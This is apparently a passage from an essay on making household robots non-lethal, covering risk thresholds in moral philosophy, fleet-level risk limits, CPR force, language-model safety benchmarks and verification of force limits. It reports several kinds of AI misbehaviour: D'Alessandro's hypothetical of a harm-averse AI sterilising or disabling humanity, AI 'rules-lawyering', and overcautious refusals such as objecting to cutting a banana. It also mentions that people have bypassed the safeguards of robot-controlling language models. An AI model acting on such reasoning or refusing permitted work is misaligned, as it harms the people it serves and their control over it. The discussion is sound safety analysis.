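The rule also defines what counts as not causing a crash, which is a weaker standard than preventing one. Suppose the front car hits a parked lorry and stops dead. The car behind is 56.5 metres back, as the rule requires. If it speeds up for a second and then brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it will hit the wreck at about 14 metres per second. If it had held its speed and then braked at 8, it would have stopped in 45 metres. Under the distance rule alone, the car is not at fault in either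 case, because the rule never required it to allow for a car that stops dead. On the comparative account, with hard braking as the default action, the gentler braking harmed anyone injured when the car hit the wreck.

A safety filter works in much the same way if it always leaves a household robot's arm room to stop. If an adult lunged into the arm's path, it would be fair to say that the robot had not caused the collision. It would be much less fair if the person were a toddler, who can't know to stay clear. A designer could also write a rule for doors, such as never holding one shut without first checking that the room is empty. The robot could follow this rule without any definition of harm, but in a fire it might have to open the door to check, which would let the smoke out.

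## How small must the chance of killing be?

A ban on killing has to specify how likely a death must be before the ban applies, because almost everything a household robot does carries some chance of causing one. Looking into the kitchen before holding the door shut makes a death less likely, but the robot may still miss a child hiding under the table. If it carries a cup of water across the room, it may spill some, and its owner may slip and die.

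In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three answers. Banning any act with a chance of killing above zero would forbid nearly everything. If the ban covered only certain death, it would forbid almost nothing, and a robot could push someone off a roof because people occasionally survive such falls. The third answer is to set a threshold probability t, above which the ban applies whatever the benefits and below which the robot may weigh the risk against them.

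### Allowed one at a time, forbidden together

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose a rule forbids the shot, whatever the benefits, if there is more than a 5% chance that he is innocent. If there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, the rule allows either shot. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

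The doubt here is whether the skier is innocent, whereas a household robot can assume that its owner is innocent and is unsure only whether it will kill them. Lazar distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty but applies the same view of risk-taking to both, and the arithmetic is the same in each case.

Huemer thinks a sensible theory should obey the principle that two rights don't make a wrong. If it is fine to do A whether or not you do B, and fine to do B whether or not you do A, then it is fine to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like that of a bomb-disposal expert who can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both. Each cut is fine only if she leaves the other wire alone. The two skiers are not connected in this way.

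A supporter of thresholds could reply that the limit covers whole sequences of acts, so that after shooting the first skier you may not shoot the second. Huemer answers with the example of criminal trials. Suppose the limit on the chance of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only people who have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being innocent. The chance that the courts have punished an innocent person passes 1% after about a thousand convictions and is above 99.99% after a million. To stay within the limit, juries would have to demand more certainty as convictions added up. If each juror counted only their own past verdicts, two members of the same jury could need different standards of proof.

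Robots make this problem much more common, because people build them to do the same thing over and over. A program that checks one act at a time will never detect a contradiction and will allow every act. The designer, who knows the program will run a million times, has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Who can complain?

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold by asking what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the risk that he himself is innocent and gets shot. No third person, "one skier or the other", has a complaint about the combined risk. The limit therefore applies to each person separately, and shooting both skiers is allowed. (Hawley (2008), in *Moral absolutism defended*, replied to Jackson and Smith in the same issue of the journal.)

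This works fairly well for a delivery robot that meets a million people once each, but not for a household robot that imposes small risks on the same person every day. If the robot does 100 things a day, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing its owner, the chance that it kills them within ten years is about 31%, which the owner can certainly complain about.

Huemer also shows that a limit on the risk to each person can allow a massacre while forbidding a single killing. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war, saving far more lives than he takes, in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities has a 10% chance of dying, so the rule allows the soldier to destroy a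 city but not to shoot the man.

*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) gives an example closer to the case of a fleet of robots. A man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, but driving will release a virus from his car. At any moment exactly one person in the world is not immune, and the virus will travel until it reaches and kills that person. Each individual's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, which would normally be small enough to ignore, but the man is almost certain to kill somebody. Surely he may not drive to the shop. A limit on each person's risk therefore can't be the only limit, though it is still worth having because it stops a designer from concentrating all the danger on a few people.

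### The liftman's dog

Tenenbaum thinks moral rules apply to kinds of intentional act, so he doesn't look for a better threshold. Killing, endangering somebody and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds, although the boundaries between them are vague. On his view, we may endanger a person only for a very significant good, but may impose trivial risks for small goods. Probability alone doesn't determine which kind an act belongs to. Tenenbaum claims to be such a bad shot that he might be more likely to kill a man by driving him somewhere than by firing a few bullets at him from ten metres, but he counts only the shooting as endangering the man.

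He also thinks that uncertainty often gives us a duty to find out. A cook who doesn't know whether a guest is vegetarian should ask, rather than just estimate the probability and serve beef. This is good advice for a robot about to hold a door shut, but the robot's program needs a test for when it has looked carefully enough. Engineers will probably have to write that test as a probability, so they will still need a threshold.

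Tenenbaum's treatment of repeated acts is more useful. A man takes his dog to work in a large office building, where a colleague he can't identify has a dangerous allergy to dogs. The dog could harm the colleague only if the lift broke down with all of them inside, so each ride carries a tiny risk, which the man is allowed to take. Then he becomes the building's liftman and spends all day in the lift. Each ride is as safe as before, but Tenenbaum thinks the man is no longer allowed to bring the dog every day. He could have called it a tragic coincidence if the colleague had fallen ill after an occasional ride, but now the colleague can fairly reply that it was bound to happen sooner or later.

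Tenenbaum therefore accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even though each would be fine by itself, which Huemer finds paradoxical. Tenenbaum's reason is that adopting a policy is a further act with its own risks.

This seems the best of the replies for a machine that repeats one act many times. The manufacturer is in the liftman's position, since it knows the policy before it sells the first robot. But Tenenbaum adds that some policies differ in kind from the acts they contain. He thinks it may be permissible to run a criminal justice system, even though it will almost certainly punish some innocent people, but not to knowingly punish one innocent person to improve the system. A manufacturer could defend its fleet in the same way. The argument would be more convincing for robots that care for people who have nobody else than for robots that fetch drinks, but in either case it doesn't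 tell an engineer how small the chance of killing must be.

### Chance constraints

Control engineers face the same difficulty when a robot can't measure the world exactly. A constraint of the form φ(x) ≥ 0 is useful only if the controller knows the state x. If it has only an estimate, an engineer can use a *chance constraint* instead:

P(φ(x) < 0) ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest acceptable probability of breaking the constraint.

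The arm that moves at 1 metre per second needs 10 centimetres to stop. Suppose the errors in its measured distance to the owner's face follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. To keep the chance of contact below 1 in 1,000, the arm has to start braking at a measured distance of 16.2 centimetres. To keep it below 1 in a million, a limit a thousand times stricter, the arm has to start at 19.5 centimetres, only 3.3 centimetres farther away.

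The extra 3.3 centimetres is a suspiciously small distance. The calculation relies on the bell curve being right about extremely rare errors, on which engineers have the least data. If the camera misses a face completely once in 10,000 times, the extra distance doesn't help in those cases. The constraint also limits the chance of touching a face, which is rarely fatal, so the engineer needs a separate estimate of how often contact would kill.

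The chance of a violation also depends on the number of checks. A controller that checks its constraint 100 times a second makes 360,000 checks in an hour. With a limit of 1 in a million on each check, the chance of at least one violation in that hour could be about 30% if the errors are independent, or as low as 1 in a million if one persistent error affects every check. Adding up the chances for each check gives an upper bound, here 36%, whether or not the errors are related. An engineer who wants to keep the total below δ over n checks can therefore allow δ/n for each check.

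### Per act, per day or per fleet

Suppose a company runs 10,000 household robots, and each does 100 things a day that could conceivably kill somebody. That makes a million risky acts a day. If each act has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, there will be an average of one death a day, and the chance of at least one death on a given day is about 63%. The table compares this one-in-a-million limit with two others, assuming that every act carries the maximum risk allowed.

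| What the limit covers | Limit on the chance of a death | Allowed chance per act | Average deaths a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 365 |
| One robot's day | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | about 4 |
| The whole fleet's year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 36 billion | 0.01 |

A limit per act is the easiest to program, but a designer can evade it by dividing one act into several. Tenenbaum imagines someone who is told he may not shoot at Mary with four bullets in a six-chamber gun, and who asks whether he may instead fire six such guns at her with one bullet in each. The chance that at least one bullet is fired is about 67% in both cases. A designer could likewise count a robot's crossing of a room as one act or as fifty steps, and the second count would allow fifty times the risk.

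A daily limit prevents this, but a robot that has used up its allowance making lunch might refuse to carry its owner out of a fire that evening. The designer could exempt acts that make the owner's death less likely overall, but the robot would then have to recognise them.

A fleet limit controls the total number of deaths most directly, but it has odd effects. If the company sold ten times as many robots, each would have to be ten times safer, even though it would be doing the same work in the same kind of kitchen. The company might also split into ten smaller companies, each with its own allowance.

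A limit on the chance of *any* death has a worse flaw, because it ignores how many people die. Suppose a faulty software update has a one-in-a-million chance of making every robot kill its owner. The fleet easily meets the yearly limit in the table, even though the update could kill 10,000 people at once. A regulator should therefore limit the average number of deaths as well, and set a separate limit on disasters that kill many people.

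It makes sense for the regulator and the company to handle the fleet's total, because they are the ones who decide how many robots to allow. They can then work backwards to a limit for each act and program that into the robots, which don't need to know what the rest of the fleet is doing. A cap on each person's yearly risk would deal with the complaint that Aboodi and colleagues care about. (Safety standards for machines also set limits on how often protective systems may fail.)

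### Three ways to put life first

The designer also has to decide how the robot should trade the chance of killing against everything else. There are three common methods:

- A hard constraint rules out every act whose chance of killing is above a threshold, then picks the most beneficial of the rest.
- A *lexical ordering* picks the act with the lowest chance of killing and considers benefits only to break ties, much as a dictionary looks at the second letter of a word only when the first letters match.
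- A large finite penalty subtracts W × p from the benefit of each act, where p is the chance of killing and W is the weight given to a death.

Suppose an old woman has fallen and is in pain but not in danger. The robot can phone a neighbour, prop her up with cushions or lift her into bed. The threshold is 1 in a million, and W is 20 million minutes of pain, or about 38 years.

| Act | Chance of killing her (per million) | Minutes of pain spared | Benefit minus penalty |
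|---|---|---|---|
| Phone a neighbour | 0.01 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Prop her up | 0.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Lift her into bed | 2 | 100 | 60 |

The lexical ordering makes the robot phone the neighbour, the hard constraint makes it prop her up, and the penalty makes it lift her.

A lexical ordering would give up any benefit for the slightest reduction in risk. Tenenbaum describes a boatman who sees three people drowning in each of two bays and can reach only one bay in time. His chance of success is 98% in one and 97% in the other, and Tenenbaum thinks the boatman may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance. A lexical ordering that put saving lives first would always send him to the bay with the 98% chance. It would also make a robot act on differences it can't measure, since its estimates are rough and a difference of one percentage point could easily be an error. The designer could treat small differences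 as ties, but then action A might tie with B, and B with C, while A was clearly safer than C.

A hard constraint has the opposite problem, because it treats all acts below the threshold as equally safe and gives no guidance when every available act is above it. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a machine that must choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. If the rule prohibits both, it gives the machine no reason to prefer the thousand deaths. Engineers can add a fallback that picks the smallest violation, which amounts to using a lexical ordering in emergencies.

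Huemer prefers a finite weight, which avoids the problem of the two skiers because risks and benefits add up at the same rate. If one act is worth its risk, so are a million independent acts of the same kind, and the robot and the fleet manager never disagree. But a finite weight lets the robot do something certain to kill somebody if the benefit is large enough. With the weight in the example, the robot would be allowed to kill one person to spare 21 million people a minute's pain each. Huemer would answer that a designer can choose a far larger weight, so that only extreme benefits could justify a killing. Tenenbaum objects to the whole method. People who believe in strict moral rules aren't trying to produce as much of some measurable good as possible, so for them the product W × p doesn't represent anything.

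For a household robot, it seems best to combine a hard constraint against anything with a substantial chance of killing with a finite penalty for the tiny risks of ordinary work. D'Alessandro reports that the philosopher Barrington similarly wants any adequate theory to forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, let good consequences justify small enough risks, and still make the agent minimise the severity of violations. D'Alessandro says no theory has yet won wide acceptance, though philosophers are still trying. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves which types of theory with moral constraints can and cannot handle risk.

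### When a harm-averse AI is dangerous

D'Alessandro's main argument is that rules against harm would not by themselves make a powerful AI safe. Many moral theories hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, so a harmful act is wrong unless its benefits far outweigh its harms. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure. If the pleasure doesn't far outweigh the pain, this rule implies that having children is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar reaches the same conclusion by a similar argument, and adds that it would be better if humans became extinct.

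A machine that believed this might refuse to help people have children, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro replies that its owners would then probably replace it. He also describes a more dangerous possibility, in which the machine expects people to use it to create enormous numbers of new people, for instance by settling other galaxies. If its rule is to minimise the harm it does over its whole existence, it may decide to disable or kill the roughly 10 billion people alive now to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more.

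Most versions of a ban on killing would block that plan, because they forbid killing now even to prevent a greater wrong later. But D'Alessandro points out that the machine might still sterilise everyone non-lethally, if it judged this permissible, or persuade people to stop having children. Humanity could then die out without the machine killing anyone, however low the designers set the threshold.

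Mogensen and MacAskill make a related argument that strict rules against harm forbid almost all action. Even a trip to the shops can slightly change when other people conceive a child, and therefore which children are born. The shopper is then a partial cause of every harm in those children's lives. D'Alessandro endorses Unruh's reply that if an act, judged beforehand, doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, the reason against doing the harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. This reply would let a household robot go shopping, but it doesn't clearly answer the argument about having children.

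D'Alessandro's critics could also object that someone who found that their moral theory recommended extinction would normally conclude that the theory was wrong. D'Alessandro agrees, but thinks we can't count on an AI to do the same. Replying to comments on a 2023 draft, D'Alessandro also agreed that a powerful AI might be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering". The reply stressed that an agent's behaviour depends on more than the wording of its rules. An AI trained on human writing may well share our common sense about extinction, but its designers would have to test for that separately.

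The argument is much less worrying for limited machines. D'Alessandro accepts that moral rules may be useful in less capable or more specialised systems, and a robot arm that can only fetch cups cannot sterilise anybody.

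## What harm does a force limit miss?

A robot arm that can only fetch cups could kill its owner by bringing them a cup of bleach. Bleach weighs about as much as water, so a limit on contact force would not prevent this. The limit can also stop a robot from using the force needed to save a life. As before, harm means leaving somebody in worse bodily health than if the robot had done nothing.

### When saving a life takes force

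If the owner collapses and their heart stops, someone has to push down on the middle of their chest about 110 times a minute to keep blood moving until an ambulance comes. The American Heart Association recommends pushing the chest in about 5 centimetres, and no more than 6. *Finite Element Analysis of a Rib Cage Model*, a computer simulation, estimates that this takes about 500 newtons for 5 centimetres and 550 for 6.

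A collaborative robot pressing on the chest of somebody lying on the floor is limited to 140 newtons. If depth is proportional to force, that would push the chest in by about 1.4 centimetres. Chests vary in stiffness and the simulation may be quite inaccurate, but a robot that kept to the limit would almost certainly press too gently for CPR.

Chest compressions that work often break bones. *Rib fractures after chest compressions for cardiac arrest* reports that half of the intensive-care patients who had chest scans after a cardiac arrest had broken ribs, and that a third had at least three. Other studies give rates from 13% to 97%, according to *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) complications encountered in forensic autopsy cases*. Some of that variation is probably due to differences in method. *Analgesic Use in Patients during Cardio-Pulmonary Resuscitation* lists studies that used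 X-rays, CT scans or autopsies, and autopsies cover only patients who died. In one set of autopsies, 65% of people who had received compressions by hand had broken ribs, compared with 79% in a group that included machine compressions.

Someone whose heart has stopped will die if nobody does anything, so a robot that broke three of their ribs and kept them alive would have left them far better off. (Patients with three or more broken ribs were less likely to recover well, but this doesn't show that the fractures held them back. Frail patients may simply have both more fractures and worse recoveries.)

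A robot giving CPR would need a minimum limit as well as a maximum, because pressing too gently is as dangerous as pressing too hard. It would also be better to limit depth than force, because a stiff chest needs a harder push. *Utility of CPR Machine Power and Change in Right Atrial Pressure* describes a motorised device, tested on animals, that measures how far it has pressed and goes no deeper than 5 centimetres. But limiting depth doesn't help the robot detect whether the heart has stopped. If the owner had only fallen asleep on the floor, the same compressions could break their ribs without helping them.

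Surgery needs very little force because a scalpel's edge is thin. If the edge touches the skin along 10 millimetres and is a hundredth of a millimetre wide, a push of one newton produces a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. That is about five times the highest pressure at which pain began in the collision experiments on men. A force limit of 10 newtons would allow both the operation and a fatal cut to the neck, and a pressure limit would prevent both.

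Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used a language model to find cases where a written rule goes wrong and to amend the rule. Asimov's First Law, read literally, forbids a life-saving operation, so the amended version introduces the idea of minimising harm. This allows the surgery, but it also replaces a ban on harm with a trade-off between harms.

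### Killing gently

A robot could kill someone while touching them lightly or not at all. It could give its owner the wrong pills, block the only exit during a fire, or put a pan of oil on a hot stove and leave it unattended.

A force limit would not prevent many of the fatal accidents that happen at home. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the US National Safety Council, which counted nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in 2023. Typically more than half of such deaths happen at home, and the main causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. A household robot could contribute to all five by leaving a wet floor, giving a child a pill, forgetting a pan on the stove, serving a toddler whole grapes, or running a bath and leaving it unattended. The figures suggest that hard blows from machines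 are a small part of what makes a home dangerous, but they come from homes that mostly have no robots, so they don't predict how robots would kill people.

A robot needs the same force to hand someone a peanut biscuit whether or not they have an allergy, so lowering the force limit wouldn't help. To avoid harm, the robot has to know what the biscuit contains and whether the person who will eat it is allergic.

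Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this kind of protection *semantic safety*. The term covers common-sense precautions too numerous to list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, not serving peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy and not pointing a knife at a person. Language models have learned much of this common sense from human writing, so researchers have tried using them to judge a robot's plans.

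### A constitution for office robots

*AutoRT* (Ahn et al., 2024) gave its robots an early constitution, written when language models were much weaker than they are now. It left out Asimov's duty to prevent harm because the robots could do so little. It also ranked self-protection above obedience, because the robots were more likely to need protection from people's requests than people were to need protection from the robots. Other rules barred the robots from lifting anything heavier than a book or attempting jobs that need two arms.

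The rules made a large difference in a deliberately difficult test. Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things such as people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, and asked a language model to suggest tasks. Only 9 of its 50 suggestions were safe and feasible without the rules, compared with 35 of 50 with them. A second check then applied the same rules to this second set of 50. It kept 30 tasks, including five unacceptable ones, and rejected ten of the 35 acceptable ones. Rejecting acceptable tasks matters little when a robot is only collecting data, but a home robot that refused more than a quarter of reasonable requests would soon annoy its owner.

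In ordinary scenes, the second check missed 14 of the 31 unsuitable tasks among 259 suggestions. Human operators then rejected those 14. Some unsuitable tasks may have been impossible for the robot rather than dangerous, so these figures don't measure how often the robots would have hurt someone.

Most of the rules apply to particular kinds of object. The robot may not handle a knife or a computer, but a bottle of pills is not sharp, electrical or alive, so only the general ban on injuring people covers it. That ban works only if the model identifies the pills as dangerous.

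### Testing a model's common sense

In 2025 Sermanet and colleagues released the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of questions about danger. A typical question describes a situation, gives an instruction and asks whether the instruction is undesirable. Some questions are based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. A language model turned each report into a scene with instructions. In one scene, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and one instruction is "Forget to use the guard."

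Other questions start from pictures of ordinary homes and offices. One model suggested adding something that would make the scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator edited the picture. The first model then wrote instructions to go with the edited picture and a description of the robot's job. The job matters because cutting the leg off a table with a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.

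The correct answer is the one most human raters voted for. This works well for obvious dangers, but it measures agreement with the raters' opinions rather than whether anybody would get hurt. "Undesirable" is also broader than "harmful", because people may dislike an instruction that would injure nobody.

Sermanet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without written rules. They also ran a stress test that reversed the model's sense of good and bad but left the written rules in force. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the human raters.

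| Written rules | Ordinary test | Stress test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Constitution with the best average | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure is the 84.3% average, but the rules improved the ordinary score by only about four percentage points. Even that gain may be overstated, because the model was asked whether an instruction violated the rules when it had them, and whether the instruction was undesirable when it didn't. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the question about undesirability is more ambiguous, which puts the model without rules at a disadvantage.

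The constitution with the best average is also nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% on the ordinary test. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that such scores mainly reflect the common sense the model already had. That seems right, since three words can't give much guidance about specific hazards such as mandolines.

The stress test gives a better reason to write rules down, because the model did worse than chance without them but kept most of its accuracy with the longest constitutions. A specific rule, such as staying inside a fence, leaves less to the model's judgement. Even so, people have bypassed the safeguards of language models that control commercial robots.

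Automatically written rules can also be odd. One was "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision." A robot following this rule with no adult watching could lean on the kitchen door to keep it shut but could not open it to let anyone out. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items.

### Knowing about danger and acting safely

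Jindal and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, released a second version of the benchmark later in 2025. Its questions are closer to the decisions a robot has to make. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her immediately. The model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity, and predict how the action would change the risk.

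GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which were leading models at the time, correctly named the likely injury in about 92% of the written scenes. They were worse at predicting the effect of an action, which the best of them got right only 74% of the time. They also recognised dangers less reliably in video than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1.

The score for judging actions doesn't show how often a model would approve something dangerous. Only 41 of the 319 proposed actions made an injury more likely, so a model that got all 41 wrong and everything else right would score 87%. A designer needs a separate error rate for those 41 actions.

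Timing is another difficulty. Jindal and colleagues asked the models for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by about 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 75 centimetres.

The models did worst at following written limits on the robot's own body. Given a picture and a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", they had to point to the objects that the robot could safely handle. They pointed to a forbidden object in 39% to 75% of cases. Longer reasoning generally helped, and a robotics model that Jindal and colleagues trained on just 200 examples broke the rules least often. The researchers did not run the test without written limits, so the results don't show how much the limits helped.

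Much stronger models have appeared since then and would probably score higher. But Jindal and colleagues discarded questions on which the human raters disagreed too much, so the benchmark leaves out many of the unclear situations a real robot would meet.

A model that can recognise a danger may still go ahead if told to. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which agents in a simulated home were told, for example, to put bread on the stove and turn the stove on. Even the most cautious of the eight agents refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. This was one of the first tests of its kind, so the agents are probably older than today's models. The survey also describes a later test in which many agents noticed a hazard but still made an unsafe plan.

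Simulated tests have their own weakness. *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that a single action can immediately change the risks, which a fixed list of questions can't capture. It also points out that resetting a simulation doesn't show that a robot could recover from its mistake. For example, if a simulated robot sets fire to a kitchen, the reset restores the kitchen before the next attempt.

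Robots can also treat some people worse than others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tests language models for discrimination in tasks that include rescue, help at home and deciding how close to stand to someone. A rescue robot that was slower to reach one group of people could let some of them die without using force on anyone.

More recent tests look at how a model controls a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether an AI agent refuses tasks that break the robot's limits, stops the robot when a person comes too close or the hardware fails, avoids giving the robot's motion model tasks it probably can't do, and asks a human for help when an instruction is unclear. The company introduced this benchmark in July 2026 along with new robot models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to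 robots* (Parada, 2026) calls one of them the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and responding to nearby people.

The company's conditions of use are more cautious. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for that model, tells users not to use it in healthcare, transport or any other work in which a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone. Read strictly, this rules out using the model in a robot that gives people their pills, and perhaps in one that cooks. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company's models are designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

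*LEASH* (2026) reports that leading general-purpose models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, can now control robots, and argues that their safety has received much less attention than their abilities. It introduces a benchmark for these robots and a safety layer that engineers could add to almost any of them.

### Using both checks

A robot's instructions can be checked for meaning before a force limit applies to its movements. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain", which they have not built, to check every instruction passing from the robot's main model to its motor controllers. The controllers could then limit the arm's force as it moves. *AutoRT* already had several layers of protection. Its robots paused if the force on a joint passed a threshold, and each had a physical stop button. A person kept them in sight unless barriers closed off the area, and staff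 removed dangerous objects beforehand.

The two checks catch different mistakes, as these examples show.

| What the robot is about to do | Force limit | Check on meaning | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a cup into its owner's mouth | Slows the arm | Allows the task | A light knock |
| Leave oil heating on the stove | No effect | Refuses | No fire |
| Press on the chest of an owner whose heart has stopped | Blocks the push | Allows the task | The owner dies unless somebody else helps |
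| Hand over pills from a mislabelled bottle | No effect | Allows the task | Poisoning |
| Hold the kitchen door shut with an unseen person inside | No effect | Allows the task | Death from smoke |

Combining a check on meaning with a force limit gives much less protection than it seems to if most dangerous plans don't involve excessive force. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot would otherwise carry out 1,000 dangerous plans, of which 200 involve pushing somebody too hard and 800 don't. If the check on meaning stops 90% of each kind and the force limit stops 95% of the remaining forceful plans, one forceful plan and 80 others get through. A perfect force limit would reduce the total only from 81 to 80. An engineer should therefore multiply the two layers' failure rates only if both can detect the same harm.

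The layers can also fail together. If both rely on one camera to find people, anyone the camera misses loses both protections. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* cites work by Hundt and colleagues in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. A robot with that fault would protect some people less than others, however good its rules were. A separate sensor, such as one that detects touch, would make a shared failure less likely.

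A harder design question is whether the check on meaning should be able to switch off the force limit in an emergency, such as when someone needs chest compressions. This could save somebody whose heart has stopped, but one misjudgement by a language model could also make the robot push on a sleeping person with 500 newtons of force. For a general household robot, it seems safer to let the check on meaning tighten the force limit but never loosen it. The robot could still call an ambulance, unlock the front door and fetch a machine made for chest compressions. If nobody was there to use the machine, the owner might die because of this rule.

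Some mistakes would get past both layers even if each worked as its designers intended. The check on meaning may approve a plan that is safe when the robot starts but becomes dangerous later, for instance if somebody walks into the kitchen through another door. It may also approve each of several requests that are dangerous only in combination. A robot could hand over a safe dose of painkillers five times in one evening. Neither layer does anything when the robot has no plan to check, so a robot that ignores a pan its owner has left on the stove passes both. (Whether it has then done harm depends on what its job was.)

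Simple devices could prevent many of these accidents. The robot could scan a barcode before handing over medicine and keep a record of the doses. A stove that switches itself off when a pan overheats would help even if the robot did not detect the overheating.

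## How could a limit on force be verified?

A manufacturer that calls its household robot non-lethal could mean that the controller keeps the robot's force below a limit, that a force below the limit doesn't injure people, or that the robot never kills anyone. Each claim needs different evidence. A mathematical proof and a reliability analysis can support the claim about the controller. Showing that the limit prevents injury takes measurements of collisions and data on how much force bodies can withstand. Neither kind of evidence shows that the robot will never kill, because it could stay below a harmless force while handing its owner the wrong pills. (Injury here means damage to somebody's body compared with its condition just before the contact, which is what impact tests try to predict.)

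### What a proof about a controller assumes

A barrier function can be used to prove that a robot will stay within its energy limit, but the proof applies to a real arm only if the arm's mass matches the value in the equations, its sensors measure speed correctly and its motors carry out commands.

Fairly small errors can put a robot over its limit. Near a free chest, the 10 kg arm in the earlier example may have up to 1.96 joules of kinetic energy, which it reaches at 0.63 metres per second. If it is carrying a 2 kg pan that the controller has no record of, it has about 20% too much energy at that speed. If a speed sensor reads 10% low, the energy can rise 23% above the limit. If a motor jams on and pushes with 100 newtons for a hundredth of a second before the brake engages, the arm's energy ends up about a third above the limit.

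An engineer can allow for these errors by proving that the limit holds even when they occur, within set ranges. For example, the proof could cover any pan up to 2 kg, any speed reading up to 10% low and a motor that jams for up to a hundredth of a second, all at once. The arm would then have to keep its measured speed below about 0.44 metres per second. The proof still wouldn't cover anything outside those ranges, such as a 3 kg pan. Zanella and colleagues point out that friction and flexing in the joints also make an arm's effective mass uncertain.

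The proof also takes the limit itself for granted. If somebody typed 19.6 joules instead of 1.96, the controller would provably keep to 19.6.

### How often may the safety system fail?

Parts also break. Engineers therefore add *safety functions*, such as a monitor that stops the arm if it moves too fast, and estimate how often each will fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes the 2025 requirements of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. For most robots, one new option is to show that a safety function has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous running. A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night could still have about 39 such failures a year.

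Most of those failures would hurt nobody. When a speed monitor breaks, the arm becomes dangerous only if the main controller also commands too much speed before anyone notices the fault. Engineers calculate the failure rate because 258 years is too long to observe a robot. They base the calculation on how long the components last, whether the system has a backup channel and how many of its own faults it can detect.

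The least reliable safety function in a chain can limit the reliability of the whole chain. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a protective stop that has to halt both a robot and its gripper. If the robot's stop has a lower reliability grade than the gripper's, the combined stop gets no more than that lower grade. Earlier editions of the standard required the same high grade for all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the new edition lists a default grade for each function, which the designer can accept or replace after a detailed risk assessment.

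The revision also defines a class of robot whose safety depends much less on electronics. The moving parts of a Class I robot weigh no more than 10 kg, and it cannot move faster than 0.25 metres per second or push harder than 50 newtons, even with its safety functions switched off. Without a load, it has at most about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. The manufacturer must measure the force in a prescribed test. Because the hardware is weak, the standard accepts a lower reliability grade for the safety functions.

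This is the easiest kind of force limit to verify, but it doesn't guarantee painless contact. Half of the German researchers' volunteers felt pain in the jaw muscle at 15 newtons or less, so Ferraro and colleagues can't be right that 50 newtons is below the pain threshold everywhere the researchers tested. It is below the standard's own force limits, the strictest of which is 65 newtons, for the face.

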